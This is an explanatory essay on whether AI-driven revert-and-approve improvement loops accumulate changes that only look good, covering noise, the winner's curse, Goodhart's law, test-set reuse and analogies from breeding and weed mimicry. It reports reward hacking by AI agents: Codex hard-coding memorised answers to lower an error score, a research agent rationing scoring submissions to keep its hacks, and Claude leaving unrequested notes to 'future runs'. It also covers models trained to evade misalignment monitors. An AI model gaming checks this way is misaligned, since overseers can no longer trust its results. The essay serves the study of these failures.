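# Do Loops That Revert Failures and Keep Approved Changes Select for Changes That Only Look Good?

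## How the loop works and what is in question

A revert-and-approve loop is a procedure for improving a piece of software, or an AI system, through a long series of small trials. Something proposes a change to the current version, and a check measures the result. If the change fails, the loop rolls it back. If it passes, often with a person's approval, the changed version becomes the starting point for the next trial. Programmers have long worked in roughly this way. By 2026, AI agents (language models that can edit files and run commands on their own) were proposing the changes, sometimes a hundred in a night. In some loops, the software being improved was itself an agent.

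Such a loop can select only on what its check detects. When this differs from what the people running the loop want, the loop may accumulate changes that only look good instead of real improvements.

### One round, step by step

Many later loops copy *autoresearch*, a small code repository that Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher and founding employee of OpenAI, published in March 2026. In it, an agent tries to improve `train.py`, the program that trains a small language model. The agent may change anything in that file but may not touch `prepare.py`, which contains the data preparation and the evaluation. The human writes the agent's instructions in plain English in `program.md`.

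One round of a revert-and-approve loop, with autoresearch filling in the details, runs as follows.

1. The agent takes a copy of the current version. Git, a program that stores snapshots of code ("commits") and can restore any of them, holds that version as the latest commit on a branch.
2. The agent proposes a change by editing the training program, and commits the edit.
3. The agent runs the check. Training lasts five minutes whatever the edit was, and the evaluation code then computes a single score, validation bits per byte. Verdent, a software vendor with a guide to the system, gives the arithmetic: take the model's total prediction error on the validation text, divide by the length of the text in bytes, and convert to bits. Lower is better.
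4. If the score improved, the commit stays. If it did not, Git resets the code to where the round began.
5. In some loops a person now looks at the change and accepts or refuses it. Autoresearch leaves this step out.
6. The loop promotes the surviving version: it becomes the copy from which the next round starts.

At five minutes a run, the loop completes about twelve experiments an hour. *From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model* (2026), which applies the same loop to medical AI, reprints a lightly adapted version of the instructions. They tell the agent to "advance" the branch after an improvement, to reset after a failure, and not to pause to ask the human whether to continue. They also tell it to record every result in a file that Git does not track. A reset therefore removes the code of a failed idea but leaves the record of the failure, which the agent can read later.

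Most proposals fail. Kahn (2026) reported in *'The Karpathy Loop'* that Karpathy's agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 improvements. In a smaller run that a user described for O'Reilly, the agent kept 9 of 40 changes, discarded 28 and crashed on 3. Verdent's guide calls the mechanism a ratchet and attributes its one-way improvement to Git. The recorded score can only improve, but it measures performance on one fixed text after five minutes of training.

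### Where a person comes in

The gate is whatever decides if a change stays. In autoresearch it is fully automatic and compares one number with another. Karpathy, as quoted by Kahn, expected larger versions to work much the same way, with swarms of agents tuning small models and humans "(optionally)" contributing "on the edges".

Other designs require approval from a person or a stand-in for one. The ai4scientist lecture notes list three policies for the same loop: keep a change if the score improves, keep it regardless, or pause and ask a human. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a textbook, describes a nightly software-repair loop in which each fix must pass the tests, and a separate review agent must then approve it. *Embodied Turing Machines* (2026) has several agents rewriting a robot's code at once, each in its own copy. The loop compares their versions by how often the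 simulated robot succeeds, and keeps the current code in use unless one of them is accepted.

A person can also approve the whole batch at the end. Tobias Lütke, the head of Shopify, ran a variant of autoresearch on Liquid, the company's template engine. In *Shopify/liquid*, Willison (2026) reports that about 120 automated experiments led to one pull request (a proposed code change submitted for review) of 93 commits, with a headline figure of 53% faster parsing and rendering. The reviewer has to judge 93 changes together rather than a single edit. An automatic gate has already chosen these changes for their benchmark results, and the rejected attempts are not included.

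### Four outcomes

Every change either improves what the people running the loop want or does not, and the gate either keeps it or rolls it back.

| | Gate keeps the change | Gate rolls it back |
|---|---|---|
| Change improves the target | real progress | false rejection |
| Change does not improve the target | false pass | correct rejection |

Noise alone can cause false passes. Two training runs of identical code give slightly different scores because training involves random choices. In *Who Moved the Frontier?*, Zanolini and Le (2026) submitted a change to a small language model's code that only renamed a variable, which cannot make the model better. In twenty comparisons, each between one run of the changed code and one fresh run of the old code, the check accepted the change 8 times.

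That is about what theory predicts. Suppose a change has a true gain μ, the measured difference has normally distributed noise with standard deviation s, and the gate requires a margin δ. The chance of acceptance is then 1 − N((δ − μ)/s), where N is the standard normal distribution function. A useless change has μ = 0, so with no margin its chance of acceptance is one half.

The obvious fix is to run more trials and require a clear margin. *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy* (2026) does this by first measuring how much the score varies between random seeds, then crediting a change only when the gain clearly exceeds that variation. But a stricter gate also rejects more good changes. Zanolini and Le's simulated challenge uses three runs per side and a margin of 30.9 thousandths of a bit per byte, with noise of 37.9 on a single run. A useless change then passes 16% of the time. By the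 same formula, this gate would reject a real gain of 20 about 64% of the time, compared with about 35% for a single-run gate with no margin. These percentages are specific to their set-up, since the noise in their own training recipes ranged from 11 to 112, but the trade-off arises wherever real gains are small relative to the noise.

Noise inflates the measured gains of accepted changes, even when accepting them was correct, because a change is more likely to pass if its run was lucky. Economists call this effect the winner's curse. In Zanolini and Le's simulation, the accepted changes had a total measured gain of 6,974 but a total true gain of 3,194. Autoresearch compares each new run with the stored score of the current best version, not with a fresh run of it. If a lucky run made that score better than the code's true performance, later changes are less likely to pass, whether they are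 useless or good.

In *Beneath the Surface*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found false rejections in loops that rewrite an agent's harness, which is the instructions, code and tools around its language model. When they replayed the gate's decisions on fixed pools of candidates, stricter admission sometimes rejected the more useful versions. Their results also don't fit neatly into the table, because all sixteen agents these loops produced could do some tasks the original could not but had lost some that it could do. One gained 5.2 percentage points in reliability but lost ten tasks it had covered before, so whether it is better depends on which tasks its users need.

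### Proxy and target

The target is what the people running the loop want to improve, and the proxy is what the gate checks in its place. For autoresearch, the target is something like better ways to train language models, and the proxy is a small model's score after five minutes of training. A human reviewer also relies on a proxy, made up of the text of the change, a summary and some test results.

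People use proxies because targets are slow or expensive to measure, and a proxy can work well. Karpathy applied the twenty changes to a larger model, and Kahn reports that its training became 11% faster. Through 700 experiments, the small model's score had evidently tracked improvements that carried over to the larger one. The 11% figure is for all twenty changes together, so it doesn't show how many of them contributed.

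According to Goodhart's law, a proxy stops tracking its target, the thing it was designed to track, once people optimise for the proxy. Before anyone optimises for a score, a program usually gets a better score by being a better program, but a long search finds other ways to raise it. Researchers call it reward hacking, or specification gaming, when a proposer (the agent, or whatever else generates the changes) raises the proxy by means that do not serve the target. The renamed variable was a false pass but not a hack, because it passed only by luck.

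In *Autoresearch with Coding Agents*, Askarbekuly, Al Mdfaa and colleagues (2026) used Karpathy's loop while building an app that checks people's recitation of the Quran from memory. They had two commercial coding agents, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, write a program to identify which verses a noisy speech transcript contains. In each experiment, the agent tried one idea, kept it if the error score fell, and reset the program otherwise. Over three runs each, Claude's programs ended with an average error of 0.078 and Codex's with 0.007, compared with 2.0 for an empty program.

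Much of Codex's lead came from memorised answers. The loop scored each program on the same recordings that the agent was working from, and after every miss the failure report printed the correct verse numbers. Codex's final programs contained between 19 and 41 hard-coded verse numbers, a count that includes any legitimate constants as well as memorised answers, while Claude's contained none. One Codex program mapped a single garbled transcript straight to its answer. That line lowers the error on one recording but does not help with new recitations, and the gate could not distinguish it from a real improvement. The agents could not edit the scoring code, but this write protection, which autoresearch also relies on, did not prevent Codex from memorising answers.

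The more often an agent can check its score on a proxy, the more chances it has to exploit the proxy. Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog describes an automated research agent that could submit predictions to a scoring server without limit, which made its reward hacking worse. Capping submissions suppressed the hacking only when the cap was very tight, at around ten submissions over hundreds of hours of search. Under looser caps, the agent rationed its submissions and produced the same hacks.

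### Three separate claims

The suspicion that these loops favour changes that only look good contains three claims, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for the others.

- (a) False passes get through the gate.
- (b) The share of false passes among the kept changes grows over the rounds.
- (c) The proposer comes to produce false passes, because of what the gate accepted before.

A little notation shows how they come apart. Let q be the share of proposals that would improve the target, t the chance that the gate keeps one of those, and f the chance that it keeps one of the rest. The share of false passes among kept changes is then

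(1 − q)f / [(1 − q)f + qt].

Claim (a) is only that f is above zero. Testing it requires measuring the target independently of the gate, for example with a held-out test that the proposer never sees. The example of the renamed variable establishes the claim for single-run gates, and for most other gates the useful question is how large f is.

Claim (b) says that the whole fraction rises, so testing it requires measurements from each round. The fraction can rise even if the gate stays the same and the proposer learns nothing, because good ideas run out and q falls. For example, the single-run gate has f at 50% and t at about 65% for a real gain of 20. If half of the proposals are real gains of that size, 44% of the kept changes are useless, and this rises to 87% if only one in ten proposals is a real gain.

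Good ideas seem to run out. *Rehearse* (2026) examined optimisation logs from a system called AutoSOTA and found that the share of proposals that improved the metric fell from 70% in the first two iterations to 43% from the sixth onward. The average gain from successful proposals fell from 3.6% to 0.3%. These figures come from the proxy, so they don't measure the share of false passes. But the late gains are small, which makes them harder to tell from noise.

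Claim (c) requires the loop to change the proposer, or at least what the proposer has to work with. Selection is adaptation only if it affects later proposals, which it can do through inherited code, memory or training; otherwise it is just a filter. Many loops have such a channel even when their designers try to limit it. In *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build* (2026), the agent keeps no conversation between sessions and only committed work survives, but the agent starts each session by reading the log of earlier iterations. A test of claim (c) has to compare what a proposer offers before and after it receives the gate's verdicts, or with and without them. Askarbekuly and colleagues' experiment does not make this comparison. Codex turned to memorised answers later in its runs, which fits the claim, but it might have done so in any loop once it ran short of general ideas.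 Claude worked under the same gate and stopped early instead.

People and agents can make changes that only look good without intending to deceive anyone. Someone might rename a variable because they have run out of ideas, without expecting to gain by it. In an account published by O'Reilly, agents rewrote 13 of the author's reusable instruction files, and 3 came back with faults that only a manual review caught. Two of the faulty edits look like ordinary tidying. One agent had removed a step that asked the user a question, because nobody had written down why the step was there. Another had made a description so precise that it no longer matched the misspelled requests real users type.

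Adaptation can also happen without intention. If the surviving code contains a shortcut, the next proposal builds on it, whatever the proposer intends. Codex broke no rule in its instructions when it memorised verses. In the same project, Claude twice saved unrequested notes to its long-term memory addressed to "future runs", and later runs didn't receive them only because the experimenters never reused a directory. Askarbekuly and colleagues saw no need to assume an adversary in either case, because an agent with a command line and a score to improve will use whatever information it can reach.

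## What the theory of selection predicts

Two gates that make the same mistakes at the same rate can still produce very different results, depending on whether their verdicts influence what the proposer offers next. In the simpler case, filtering, they do not.

### Filtering

In 2025 Matt MacDermott, an AI safety researcher, published an example about testing AI models for misalignment, or having aims other than those their developers intended. A developer has a list of training ideas, 90% of which produce a misaligned model, and a test that 90% of aligned models pass and 90% of misaligned models fail. The developer picks an idea at random, trains a model and tests it. If the model fails, the developer throws it away and tries another idea, repeating this until a model passes.

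*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, a forum essay on whether to train AI systems against the tools that monitor them, summarizes its example as one where the surviving model has about a 50% chance of being aligned. Of 100 models, 10 are aligned and 9 of those pass. The other 90 are misaligned, and 9 of those also pass, so half of the models that pass are aligned. Bayes' rule gives the same answer. The odds of aligned to misaligned start at 1 to 9, and an aligned model is nine times as likely to pass, so the odds after a pass are 1 to 1.

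Only 18 models in 100 pass, so the developer needs 5.6 attempts on average. A failure does not affect the next candidate, so a pass has the same 50% chance of being false whether it comes on the first attempt or after thirty failures. Retrying takes time and money but does not raise the share of false passes.

The outcome depends heavily on what share of models are aligned to begin with and how much more likely those models are to pass the test. In a less favourable case that MacDermott conceded, 1% of models are aligned and an aligned model is only twice as likely to pass. The odds then go from 1:99 to 2:99, so about 2% of the passing models are aligned. A second test can help a lot if its mistakes are independent of the first test's. In the original example, it would raise the odds from 1:1 to 9:1, or 90%. If both tests miss the same bad models, the second adds little.

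The attempts also have to be independent, which is doubtful when all the ideas come from one team or one language model. Suppose the 10% is an average over two equally likely situations, one in which 20% of the ideas work and one in which none do. A model that passes on the first attempt still has a 50% chance of being aligned. One that passes only after ten failures has a 19% chance, even though the test is just as accurate, because ten failures in a row make it more likely that none of the ideas work.

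### Adaptation

MacDermott compared this procedure with one in which the developer trains the model with a penalty for failing the test. He assumed that the test is easy to circumvent, meaning that every misaligned model that fails has nearly the same parameters as a misaligned model that passes. Training would then mostly turn detectable misalignment into undetectable misalignment, and a passing model would have only the original 10% chance of being aligned. This figure is a judgement about what training would probably do, whereas the 50% follows from Bayes' rule.

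A revert-and-approve loop can adapt without any such training. Suppose that at the start 10% of the proposed changes are good, 80% are visibly bad, and 10% are presentable, which means they are bad but the gate cannot tell them from good ones. The gate passes 90% of both the good and the presentable changes, and 5% of the visibly bad ones. In each later round, the proposer produces the same mix of types as the gate passed in the round before.

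| | Gate approves | Good, among kept | Visibly bad, among kept | Presentable, among kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 22% | 41% | 18% | 41% |
| Round 2 | 75% | 49% | 1% | 49% |
| Round 3 | 89% | 50% | 0% | 50% |

The visibly bad changes disappear almost at once. Good and presentable changes stay equally common, because the gate approves both at the same rate. The share of false passes among the kept changes falls from 59% to 50%, so claim (b), that this share grows over the rounds, is false for this loop. In the first round, 31% of the false passes are visibly bad, but by the third practically all are presentable. The approval rate quadruples, which could easily mislead the people running the loop, because half of the changes they keep are still bad.

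If the gate slightly prefers presentable changes, passing 95% of them and 85% of good ones, each round multiplies the ratio of presentable to good changes by 95/85, or about 1.12. A reviewer might have this preference if good changes are sometimes awkward to read. After ten rounds the ratio is about 3 to 1. The good share of kept changes rises from 39% in the first round to 44% in the second, as the visibly bad ones disappear, then falls to 25% by the tenth, when the gate approves 92% of proposals. Someone who measured only the first two rounds would conclude that the loop was working.

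If the proposer did not use the verdicts, 39% of the changes kept by the same gate would be good in every round, including the tenth. The preference compounds only because the proposer reproduces what the gate kept. If the two pass rates were reversed, the preference would compound in the other direction, reaching 3 to 1 in favour of good changes.

Failing to select against bad changes is different from selecting for them. A gate that can't detect a fault lets it through at the rate the proposer produces it. Faulty changes become more common relative to good ones only if the gate passes them more often or they are easier for the proposer to produce.

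The example also exaggerates the effect because it includes no new ideas. If the proposer draws half of its proposals from the original mix in every round, the ratio of presentable to good changes levels off just below 2 to 1. New ideas keep bringing back visible failures, but they also limit how far a small bias in the gate can shift the mix of proposals.

### A reply to MacDermott, and where loops fit

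A published reply to MacDermott accepted his use of Bayes' rule but disputed the advice that a developer should always keep a test out of training. For any way of producing candidates,

odds of good after a pass = odds of good before × (chance that a good one passes ÷ chance that a bad one passes).

Training against the test usually shrinks the last factor, because more bad candidates pass. It may also raise the odds, before the test, that a candidate is good, and only the product matters. According to the reply, the outcome depends on what else the training rewards and whether aligned models are also nearby, not just on how close failing misaligned models are to passing ones.

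Suppose that training against the test raises the share of aligned models from 10% to 30%, but misaligned models now pass 40% of the time instead of 10%, while aligned ones pass 95% of the time. The odds that a passing model is aligned are then 3/7 × 0.95/0.40, or almost 1 to 1, which is as good as MacDermott's procedure. Since 57% of the models now pass, the developer needs an average of 1.8 attempts to get a pass, compared with 5.6 under pure filtering. If the developer can make only one attempt and must use the result whether it passes or not, training is better because the chance of getting an aligned model is 30% instead of 10%. But if training makes every model pass, the test no longer distinguishes aligned models from misaligned ones, and the share of aligned models would have to rise above 50% to make up for that.

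MacDermott's comparison holds if training against a test changes only how candidates look, but the reply is right that training may also change what they are. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* describes experiments on AI models with both results. Some produced models that evade a detector, while others, mostly with stronger or more varied detectors, produced models that behave better. The essay favours using some tests in training and reserving others for evaluation. A reserved test is less useful the more often it fails on the same cases as the tests used in training.

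A revert-and-approve loop can act like MacDermott's filter or like training, depending on what happens after a rejection. If the proposer abandons the idea and tries an unrelated one, the loop is close to the filter. If the proposer revises the rejected change until it passes, and the revisions affect only what the gate checks, all 100 of his candidates eventually pass and 10% of them are good. This matches his pessimistic figure for training, although the loop involves no training. If such cosmetic revisions get only half of the rejected candidates through, 59 pass and 9.5 of them (16%) are good.

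Much therefore depends on the kind of feedback the proposer gets. An error message that identifies a broken function helps the proposer repair it, but the proposer can answer a reviewer's complaint that the description is unconvincing just by rewriting the description.

### Noisy scores

The examples so far have a gate that passes or fails each change. Many gates compare numerical scores instead, and those scores contain noise. If real gains average zero, and both the gains and the noise follow normal distributions, then

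expected real gain = measured gain × (variance of real gains ÷ total variance),

where the total variance is the variance of the real gains plus that of the noise. Suppose that real gains have a standard deviation of 1 point and the noise has one of 2 points. The variances are 1 and 4, so the fraction is 1/5, and a change that measures 5 points better is on average 1 point better. Four times as many test questions would cut the noise to 1 point and raise the fraction to 1/2. The same measured gain would then predict a real gain of 2.5. Statisticians call this correction shrinkage.

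Proposed changes to a mature system are probably harmful on average. If they lower performance by 1 point on average, with the same spread and noise as before, a measured gain of 5 predicts a real gain of only 0.2, and a measured gain below 4 predicts a loss. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) gives the general threshold for this case as the average harm multiplied by the noise variance and divided by the variance of real gains. A loop that keeps every measured improvement uses a threshold of zero, which is the best choice only when proposals are harmless on average.

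Picking the highest score out of several candidates increases the overstatement. With the first set of numbers, the best of four candidates scores on average 2.3 points above the group's mean but is really 0.5 above it. The best of sixteen scores 4.0 above and is really 0.8 above. A wider search finds better changes, but the score rises much faster than the quality. *You Don't Need To Stay in The Loop* (2026), which describes a project on improving robot controllers, reports that the best of 27 readings, each based on 100 trials, was 9.8 points too high. Theory predicts about 10 points, because a success rate near one half has a standard error of 5 points over 100 trials, and the largest of 27 normally distributed errors averages about two standard errors.

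Noise alone can also make a loop's true score fall. Suppose every change a proposer makes lowers the true score by 1 point, and the check has a noise of 2 points and uses fresh questions each time. A change then passes 31% of the time. Over 100 rounds, the loop keeps about 31 changes and the true score falls by about 31 points, while the log records about 31 improvements averaging 1.3 points each. Hu and Tang prove the general version and compare it with a result from population genetics that slightly harmful mutations can spread by chance when selection is too weak to remove them. The proposer in this example learns nothing, so a long decline in the true score while logged scores rise is not evidence that a proposer has adapted.

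To test this theory, Hu and Tang had small Qwen language models rewrite their own instructions. In each round, the model wrote four new versions, and the loop kept the best one if it beat the current version on a fixed set of questions. In some runs, they also scored every version on 600 questions that the loop never used. After the first rewrite, which often helped, only 4% to 39% of versions improved on the current one. With 16 selection questions, the winner's real advantage over the other versions was between 1% and 51% of its measured advantage, depending on the setting. The theory predicted these fractions with an average error of 0.06.

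In a pre-registered study, the loops' final scores exceeded their accuracy on unused questions by 13 to 20 points when the loops selected changes using 16 questions, and by 1 to 5 points when they used 256. The predicted decline in accuracy did not clearly appear. In the setting where earlier runs had suggested a decline, accuracy ended 0.6 points below the start, well within measurement error, while the loops' own scores rose by 12.5 points.

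One reason may be that these loops reused the same questions. A version that won by luck would then have blocked later changes, including harmful ones, as a stored lucky score does in autoresearch. Hu and Tang call this possible effect lock-in, but their experiments do not isolate it as the cause.

Stricter rules produce fewer false passes but more false rejections, as Zanolini and Le's margin did. *ScienceClaw* (2026), which describes agents that improve their own methods for scientific tasks, works through a case with two test problems. Suppose a useless change makes each problem look better with probability p and worse with the same probability. A gate that accepts any net gain passes the change with probability 2p − 3p², and one that requires improvement on both problems passes it with probability p². At p = 0.2, these are 28% and 4%. But by the same reasoning, a change that really helps,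 improving each problem half the time and harming it a tenth of the time, would pass the lenient gate 65% of the time and the strict one 25% of the time.

That drawback may explain why stricter gates did not help in practice. Hu and Tang ran complete loops with a threshold calibrated by Bayes' rule, and the results averaged 2.1 points lower than with the simple rule of keeping any measured gain, with an uncertainty of about one point. Requiring the winner to win again on a second half of the questions did no better.

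### Qualities the gate does not measure

A gate that accepts changes based only on a score can still affect other properties of the software, such as its length, readability or security. Animal and plant breeders worked out the theory of this long ago, because selecting cows for milk also changes their other traits.

The starting point is the breeder's equation, R = h²S. S is the difference in a trait's average between the selected parents and the whole population, and R is the resulting change in the next generation. Walsh (2016) defines h², the heritability, as the additive genetic variance divided by the total variance of the trait. The equation has the same form as the shrinkage formula, with genetic effects in place of real gains. If the selected parents are 10 units above average and the heritability is 0.5, their offspring will be 5 units above average, and the other 5 units are not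 passed on.

For a second trait y that the breeder ignores while selecting on x, Walsh (2023), in *Selection on Multiple Traits*, derives the correlated response:

CR_y = i_x · h_x · h_y · r_A · σ_P(y).

Here i_x is the strength of selection on x, measured in standard deviations, h_x and h_y are the square roots of the two heritabilities, and σ_P(y) is the standard deviation of y. r_A is the correlation between the inherited parts of the two traits, and it alone determines the direction of the change in y. With heritabilities of 0.5 and 0.3, selection of one standard deviation, and a standard deviation of 10 for y, the formula gives 3.9 × r_A. The ignored trait, y, rises by 1.9 if r_A is 0.5, falls by 1.9 if r_A is −0.5, and does not change if r_A is zero.

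The selected parents may well differ from the population in y even when r_A is zero. For example, good feeding might make animals both heavier and glossier. A breeder who chooses the heavy ones then gets glossier parents, but no glossier offspring. Walsh calls the first effect change within a generation, which corresponds to filtering, and the second change between generations, which corresponds to adaptation. Suppose that longer edits to a program tend to score better. A filter will keep edits that are longer than the average proposal, and the program will grow as they accumulate, but later proposals will be no longer than earlier ones. Proposals lengthen only if the proposer picks up something from the kept edits that increases both length and score. Researchers can measure edit length in real loops from the logs.

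A trait can even change in the opposite direction to the one selection favours. The LibreTexts textbook chapter *The Response of Multiple Traits to Selection* describes a finch population in which only 15% of 634 measured birds survived from 1976 to 1977. Survival favoured heavier birds with deeper bills and, once the analysis allowed for those two traits, slightly shorter bills. Average bill length in the next generation nevertheless rose from 10.63 to 10.95, because birds that inherit longer bills also tend to inherit greater weight and deeper bills. By analogy, if longer edits tend to score higher, a reviewer who mildly dislikes long edits but strongly rewards high scores could end up with a proposer that writes longer edits.

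Selection can also affect individuals that nobody selected. LibreTexts describes an experiment on stalk-eyed flies in which the experimenter selected males for long or short eye-stalks relative to their bodies but picked females at random. After ten generations, the females of the two lines differed too, with average eye-stalk-to-body ratios of 0.90 and 0.82.

Breeders' formulas apply only loosely to software loops. They reliably describe one generation, and Walsh lists what has to stay constant for them to describe more, including the environment and the genetic make-up in which the breeder estimated heritability. An AI agent that reads its own log can change its whole approach between rounds. But the formulas do imply that knowing a gate fails to measure security is not enough to predict that security will get worse. That prediction also requires knowing whether the things that raise the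 score tend to harm security.

### Four forms of Goodhart's law

In the finch and fly examples, the measured trait and the ignored one were linked. The relation between a proxy and its target can also break down under selection. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this can happen.

In the *regressional* case, the proxy equals the target plus noise, so selecting for a high proxy also selects for high noise. Shrinkage describes this case. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an essay on the theory of rational agents, gives the example of drafting basketball players by height alone, when height is only imperfectly correlated with ability. Every inexact proxy has this effect. Selection still helps on average, but less than the proxy suggests.

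In the *extremal* case, the proxy tracks the target over the ordinary range, but selection moves outside that range. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of wind gauges that read too low when the wind exceeds their design range. In autoresearch, the score after five minutes of training might at first be higher for better training methods. But a long enough search could find programs that learn quickly for five minutes and stop improving soon after.

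In the *causal* case, someone changes the proxy without changing the target. For example, a teacher can raise the grades in the register without teaching the students anything. The verse numbers that Codex wrote into its programs are another example.

In the *adversarial* case, an agent with its own aims exploits a proxy that someone else relies on. The usual example, which may not be true, is that British officials in colonial India paid for dead cobras, which led people to breed them. In a loop, this would require a proposer that knows what the gate checks and wants its changes accepted for some purpose other than the target.

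The first two forms need only selection, so a filter can produce them even when changes are proposed at random. The other two involve someone acting on the system. Which form a change belongs to depends on how it came about as much as on what it contains. If random edits produced a hard-coded answer and the gate kept it, Manheim and Garrabrant would class the result with the first two forms, although the program would look the same as one that an agent wrote on purpose.

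The forms also differ in their remedies. More test questions reduce regressional error, but they may not help if the score favours the wrong candidate. *Search Discipline for Long-Horizon Research Agents* (2026) calls this an inversion, in which one candidate gets a higher overall score by damaging a part of the problem that matters. Suppose that a change fixes five of ninety routine cases and breaks three of ten safety-critical ones, so the total rises by two. Repeating the test a thousand times would strengthen the case for accepting the change, and only scoring the two groups separately would reveal the harm.

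El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which further selection on the proxy doesn't help the target, from a strong form, in which it harms the target. They prove that which form applies depends on the tail of the distribution of the proxy's errors, that is, on how common very large errors are.

Suppose that one change in a thousand triggers a bug in the scoring code that adds 50 points, while real gains rarely exceed 3. A search that takes the best of ten candidates will pick a change that triggers the bug about 1% of the time, and will otherwise select for real gains. A search over a thousand candidates will pick such a change 63% of the time, and a search over five thousand almost always will. If triggering the bug is unrelated to quality, the longest search returns a candidate of average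 quality with a very high score. If the changes that trigger it are also harmful, the result is worse than not searching. With normally distributed errors, a longer search keeps improving the result slightly.

### One test set, many rounds

Most loops score every proposal on the same test set. This would be surprisingly safe if all the candidates were fixed in advance. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far an average over n examples is likely to differ from the true average. For k candidates fixed beforehand and scores between 0 and 1, the chance that any of the k measurements is off by more than ε is at most 2k·exp(−2ε²n). With 1,000 examples and 95% confidence, the margin of error is 4.3 percentage points for a single candidate and 8.0 for ten thousand.

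The bound fails once the choice of candidates depends on earlier scores. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) shows this with an attack on the public leaderboard of a machine-learning competition, where contestants submit predicted labels and see how many are right. The attacker knows nothing about the problem and proceeds as follows.

1. Submit many lists of random zeros and ones.
2. Keep the lists that scored better than chance.
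3. For each example, take a majority vote among the kept lists, and submit the result.

Each kept list agrees with the hidden answers slightly more than half the time. The vote adds up these slight agreements while the rest of the randomness cancels out. With 4,000 hidden answers and 400 random lists, the final submission should have an error of about 43% on the leaderboard, but its error on any other examples is still 50%. The false improvement grows with the square root of k/n, much faster than the logarithm in the bound for fixed candidates.

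Blum and Hardt designed the Ladder to limit this. It stores the best score so far. When a new submission beats that score by more than a set margin, the Ladder announces the new score, rounded to a multiple of the margin. Otherwise it repeats the old one, so the contestant learns only that the submission was not clearly better. Scores lie between 0 and 1, so only a limited number of these improvements can occur. That limits how many histories of announcements are possible, and the argument for fixed candidates then applies to all of them at once. The largest error of the announced best score grows at most as the cube root of log(k)/n. No method can do better than the square root of log(k)/n.

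Blum and Hardt point out that someone who uses a test set only to check whether the latest attempt is well above the previous best is in effect running the Ladder. They suggest this as one reason why reusing a test set often does less damage than theorists feared. A revert-and-approve loop is close to the Ladder, since the gate's decision carries one bit of information. But in autoresearch the agent can also read the exact scores of failed attempts in the log, which the Ladder withholds, and no margin is required, so even a tiny lucky improvement counts.

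Withholding exact scores may barely hurt performance. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) had AI research agents develop models on eight datasets and told them only whether each attempt beat the best so far. These agents did at least as well as agents that saw full scores. With 5,000 validation examples, at most 50 attempts and at most 7 improvements, the theory guarantees that the first accepted score is within about 2.4 percentage points of its true value and the seventh within 4.7.

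*Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) freezes each candidate before drawing a fresh sample to test it on. This removes the dependence on earlier scores but uses up data in every round. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) keeps one test set, reveals only the decisions, and divides the permitted chance of error among all possible sequences of decisions. Both methods are safer than checking the results repeatedly and stopping when they look good. In the robot project, doing that with an ordinary significance test raised the rate of false promotions to 16%, about three times the intended rate.

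These guarantees cover the gap between a score on the test examples and the score on all examples of the same kind. They don't help if the score itself favours the wrong changes, because the Ladder will then accurately report high scores for those changes. They also assume that the proposer has no other access to the test data. When Bertran and colleagues gave their agents access to the validation data and told them to maximise the validation score at all costs, that score was more than 10% better than performance on held-out data at 38 of 102 checkpoints.

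## Evolution under inspection: weeds, digital organisms and evolved programs

The agents in that last experiment were told to raise a score, whereas mutations occur without any goal. If plants or programs that change only by mutation evolve to pass a check without becoming what the people running the check want, then selection and inheritance are enough to produce changes that only look good.

### Barnyard grass in rice paddies

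Barnyard grass is among the most damaging weeds of rice. Farmers in Asia traditionally weeded their paddies by hand, pulling up whatever did not look like rice. The weeder acts as a gate, where the target is a paddy with only rice and the proxy is how each seedling looks. A weed left in the ground is a false pass.

In the 1930s the Soviet botanist Nikolai Vavilov proposed that weeds come to resemble crops through selection of this kind. McElroy's (2014) review of the idea, *Vavilovian Mimicry*, distinguishes the model (the crop), the mimic (the weed) and the operator (the person, animal or machine that tells them apart).

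Biologists long lacked genetic evidence for the idea. Zhejiang University's *Genomic sequencing on hardy weeds provides evidence on crop mimicry* (2019) reports that a team led by Longjiang Fan sequenced 328 barnyard grass samples from the Yangtze basin and divided them into mimetic, non-mimetic and mixed groups. The non-mimetic plants sprawl, with loose leaves and red or purple stem bases. The mimetic plants have compact leaves, green stem bases and a narrow tiller angle, meaning that their side shoots grow nearly upright, like those of rice. They look most like rice as seedlings.

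Crowded, flooded paddies might make any grass grow upright, whatever its genes, so the team grew its samples in the same field, where consistent differences between plants are probably inherited. In *Adaptation to agricultural environments via crop mimicry*, Fan describes planting over 800 samples in one experimental paddy in 2017, with three replicates of each, and repeating the trial with about 250 in 2018.

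The mimetic lines split from the non-mimetic ones as recently as 1,000 years ago. They were less genetically diverse, which suggests they descend from a small number of plants. The parts of their genome that showed signs of selection contained 87 genes thought to affect plant architecture, including *LAZY1*, a key gene for tiller angle.

Selection leaves such signs because a favoured gene variant spreads quickly and carries the neighbouring DNA with it. A gene can therefore lie in a selected region without having helped the plant, so the 87 genes are only candidates. Fan wrote that much work remained to identify the genes responsible.

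These signs also don't show what did the selecting. Upright growth might, for instance, help a weed reach the light among dense rice. The evidence that weeders did it is largely historical. Washington University in St. Louis' *Hiding in plain sight* dates the split to about the time of the Song dynasty, when the population of the Yangtze basin was growing fast and a quick-maturing rice allowed two harvests a year. Farmers may have weeded harder as a result. The mimic has also never become widespread in the main rice region of the United States, and Kenneth Olsen, who worked on the study, speculates that this is because farmers there use machines. But mechanised farms differ from hand-worked paddies in many other ways.

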